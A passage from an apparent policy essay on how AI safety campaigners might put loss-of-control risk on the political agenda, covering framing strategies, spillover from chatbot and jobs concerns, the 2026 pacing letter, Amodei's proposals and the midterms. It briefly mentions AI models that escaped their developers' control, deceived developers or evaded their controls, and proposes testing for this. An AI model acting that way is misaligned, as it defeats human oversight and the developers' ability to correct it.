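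When campaigners speak directly about loss of control, officials know what they are being asked to fix. This approach is also more candid. Voters who joined a campaign about chatbots and children might feel misled if they later found that its organisers cared mostly about extinction. And Coxon's warning in September got politicians' attention quickly.

Search data provide some evidence against direct warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a rise. They also considered a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect opinion. They attribute its effect to viewers knowing about Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering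 the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has comparable memories of an AI disaster.

The tone of a warning may matter as much as its subject. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, blames sensational social-media accounts for a backlash against AI safety after 2023–24. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. AI Now Institute (2025) objects instead that talk of artificial general intelligence puts one vaguely defined milestone ahead of every other goal. Campaigners can answer Amodei's criticism by being more careful, but careful wording would not answer AI Now's objection to the priority itself.

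A third strategy is to link AI to biological or cyber risk. Campaigners could then build on the agencies, budgets and legal duties that governments already have for both. Officials who test whether a model can help design a virus need access to the model, technical staff and the power to delay a release. Testing for loss of control requires the same things.

But how a problem is described helps decide which office gets it. A security agency would probably look for terrorists and hackers first. If a model deceived its own developers without helping any attacker, the agency might treat that as the company's problem. Birkland describes a similar difficulty in disaster planning after 2001, when emergency managers joined a larger and better-funded security effort and their own work suffered.

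The last option is to work through experts and officials without mass attention. Earthquake policy and the quiet switch to quantum-safe encryption are the best arguments for it. LawAI, a legal research group, supports a version it calls "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later.

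But new encryption harms few powerful interests, whereas slowing AI development would cost some of the world's richest companies money. Quiet bargaining with those companies has so far produced promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

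One person can also decide the outcome in quiet politics. In the summer of 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz reached a deal on a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls that its writer responded by saying the AI safety field kept losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later, Blackburn abandoned the deal and the moratorium failed. Supporters of state laws welcomed the result, but relying on such luck would be unwise.

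Research on disasters most strongly supports having a well-organised group of experts with proposals ready before public attention arrives. It offers less guidance on how to attract that attention. Emphasising jobs and children is the safer way to reach many people, but direct warnings are more likely to produce a law about the right problem.

### Does concern about jobs carry over?

Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy depends on spillover, their term for rules written for familiar harms that also help prevent catastrophes. For example, they expect outrage over suicides linked to chatbots to lead to rules on testing, audits, liability and transparency. Each of these rules could help with alignment, but only if lawmakers write it broadly.

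| Measure | A narrow version, for children or jobs | What alignment would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Checks that a chatbot does not encourage self-harm | Checks for deception and resistance to control, including in models that companies use only internally |
| Independent audits | Reviews of age limits and complaints | Access to the training process as well as the finished model |
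| Liability | Families and dismissed workers can sue | Penalties for dangerous conduct before anyone suffers harm |
| Transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Published figures on harm to minors or lost jobs | Reports of incidents in which developers lost control |

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that spillover is not automatic and that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans. It could even strengthen the opposition if companies persuaded people that the whole subject was a moral panic.

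The evidence is thin. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" during the suicide coverage suggests that concern about one harm can spread to AI policy in general. But in the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers grew while support for regulating AI did not. Neither finding is directly about alignment.

An experiment could test whether concern about one AI risk carries over to another. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about layoffs caused by AI, an AI system that escaped its developers' control, or something unrelated. A month later, participants would separately rate three bills: one to retrain workers, one to limit children's use of chatbots, and one to test powerful models for loss of control. They would then say which bill Congress should pass first. If the layoffs story raised ratings of the testing bill, concern would have carried over. If it only moved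 the retraining bill up the ranking, campaigns about jobs would be building support for retraining but not for testing.

Votes in Congress would be a harder test. Many new members campaigned on data centers or jobs. If they vote for a separate amendment on loss-of-control testing more often than similar members who campaigned on other subjects, that would be good evidence of spillover among legislators. Researchers would have to compare members of the same party, since Democrats may back the amendment whatever they campaigned on.

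### The events of 2026

Kingdon's three streams came unusually close together in the second half of 2026. The problem came first, when OpenAI's models escaped in July. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning of a real risk that AI capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) mentioned the OpenAI incident in a photo caption, so at least some of the audience saw the warning alongside an example.

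The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. They reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They were asking for lasting capacity while people were paying attention. Junior staff signed, and so did Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

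In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing of the most advanced AI. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with an employee's access. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Amodei still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

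These principles would provide several of the mechanisms that keep a problem on the agenda. Risk assessments are a form of regular reporting, speed limits would be a legal duty, and the evaluators would be a permanent group with a reason to raise the alarm. Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when public attention falls and the commitment is most needed.

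Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim still thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, because Democrats had called AI a top priority, their large majorities reduced the need to compromise, and the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly enough that legislators would fear them less. If the party ended up with 56 senators, it would need only four Republicans to pass a bill.

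Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, well above AP-NORC's 35% in October. But the exit poll combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for local reasons. Voters can also call something a major factor even if they would have voted the same way without it.

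If Hashim is right, AI's low rank among voters' concerns matters less than it appears to, because other worries can displace AI when people vote without keeping Congress from regulating it. People who voted about prices and a war elected a Congress that may regulate AI anyway.

That kind of support may not last, though. A majority that won on the cost of living has to show results on it. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, expects the new Congress to use its power for investigations, spending negotiations and blocking nominees as well as legislation. All of this takes up legislators' time, so AI bills could lose out in committee even if every member who promised one was sincere.

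Local votes against data centers may not help much either. By Gage's count, the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. But Newton cautions, according to Newsroom America, that banning data centers doesn't regulate AI companies, which can build elsewhere.

Hashim predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. A law with a testing duty, a budget and regular reports would support the view that a brief peak in attention can be enough. If Congress produces only hearings and restrictions on data centers, 2026 will look more like the long debate over social media.

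### Fatigue, bad law and help for incumbents

There is little sign so far that repeated alarm has worn down people's worry, although Downs expected the public to get bored and the effect of a single message usually fades within weeks. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls remained concerned about loss of control through three years of warnings. Attention faded in those years and action did not follow, so campaigners have more reason to fear indifference than exhaustion.

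Failed predictions are a bigger risk. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance of catastrophe within five years at 20%, there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens in that time and the warning looks foolish. Campaigners can reduce this risk by stating the odds plainly and by predicting smaller things that people can check sooner, such as how often new models will evade their controls next year.

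Alarm can also produce bad law. *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (Manheim, 2020) argues that the amendments' punitive provisions contributed to the loss of American manufacturing and turned business against environmental policy. In this account, the Reagan administration then cut back enforcement, the parties took opposite sides, and the resulting gridlock has blocked action on climate change. Amodei fears a similar backlash over AI.

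Manheim blames one law for changes in American manufacturing and party politics after 1970, but those changes had many other causes, and the air became much cleaner. Peters and Hogwood are more moderate. They found that governments that do a lot in a short time inevitably make mistakes, then go back and set up better arrangements. In commerce, replacements of existing organisations rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. This pattern of correction is reassuring about clumsy rules, which Congress can amend, but less so about a rule that allows an irreversible accident. A law could reduce both risks by requiring tests and reports now and setting a date for Congress to review the stricter provisions.

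The third objection is that frightened legislators will adopt rules that favor the biggest companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's own staff earn, Karpf argues, many will end up applying for jobs there, and without legal backing they will become as dependent on the company as Enron's auditors were on Enron.

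Anthropic has also spent money on politics, giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of the AI safety movement's political fundraising, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. But Gage lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman as giving $25 million to a network that opposes state regulation and warns that rules entrench incumbents. That donation would be odd if strict rules simply benefited established AI companies, since Brockman leads one.

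Amodei answers part of the objection in his November essay. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Both would limit what a large company could gain by shaping a federal bill. Mowshowitz agrees with both but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so rules modelled on them could favour Anthropic and still fail to make AI safe.

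Karpf's own argument also favours binding rules. He says the bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent work only because the government requires them. Congress could meet much of the objection by having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on the companies, and by barring evaluators for some years from working for a company they had inspected.
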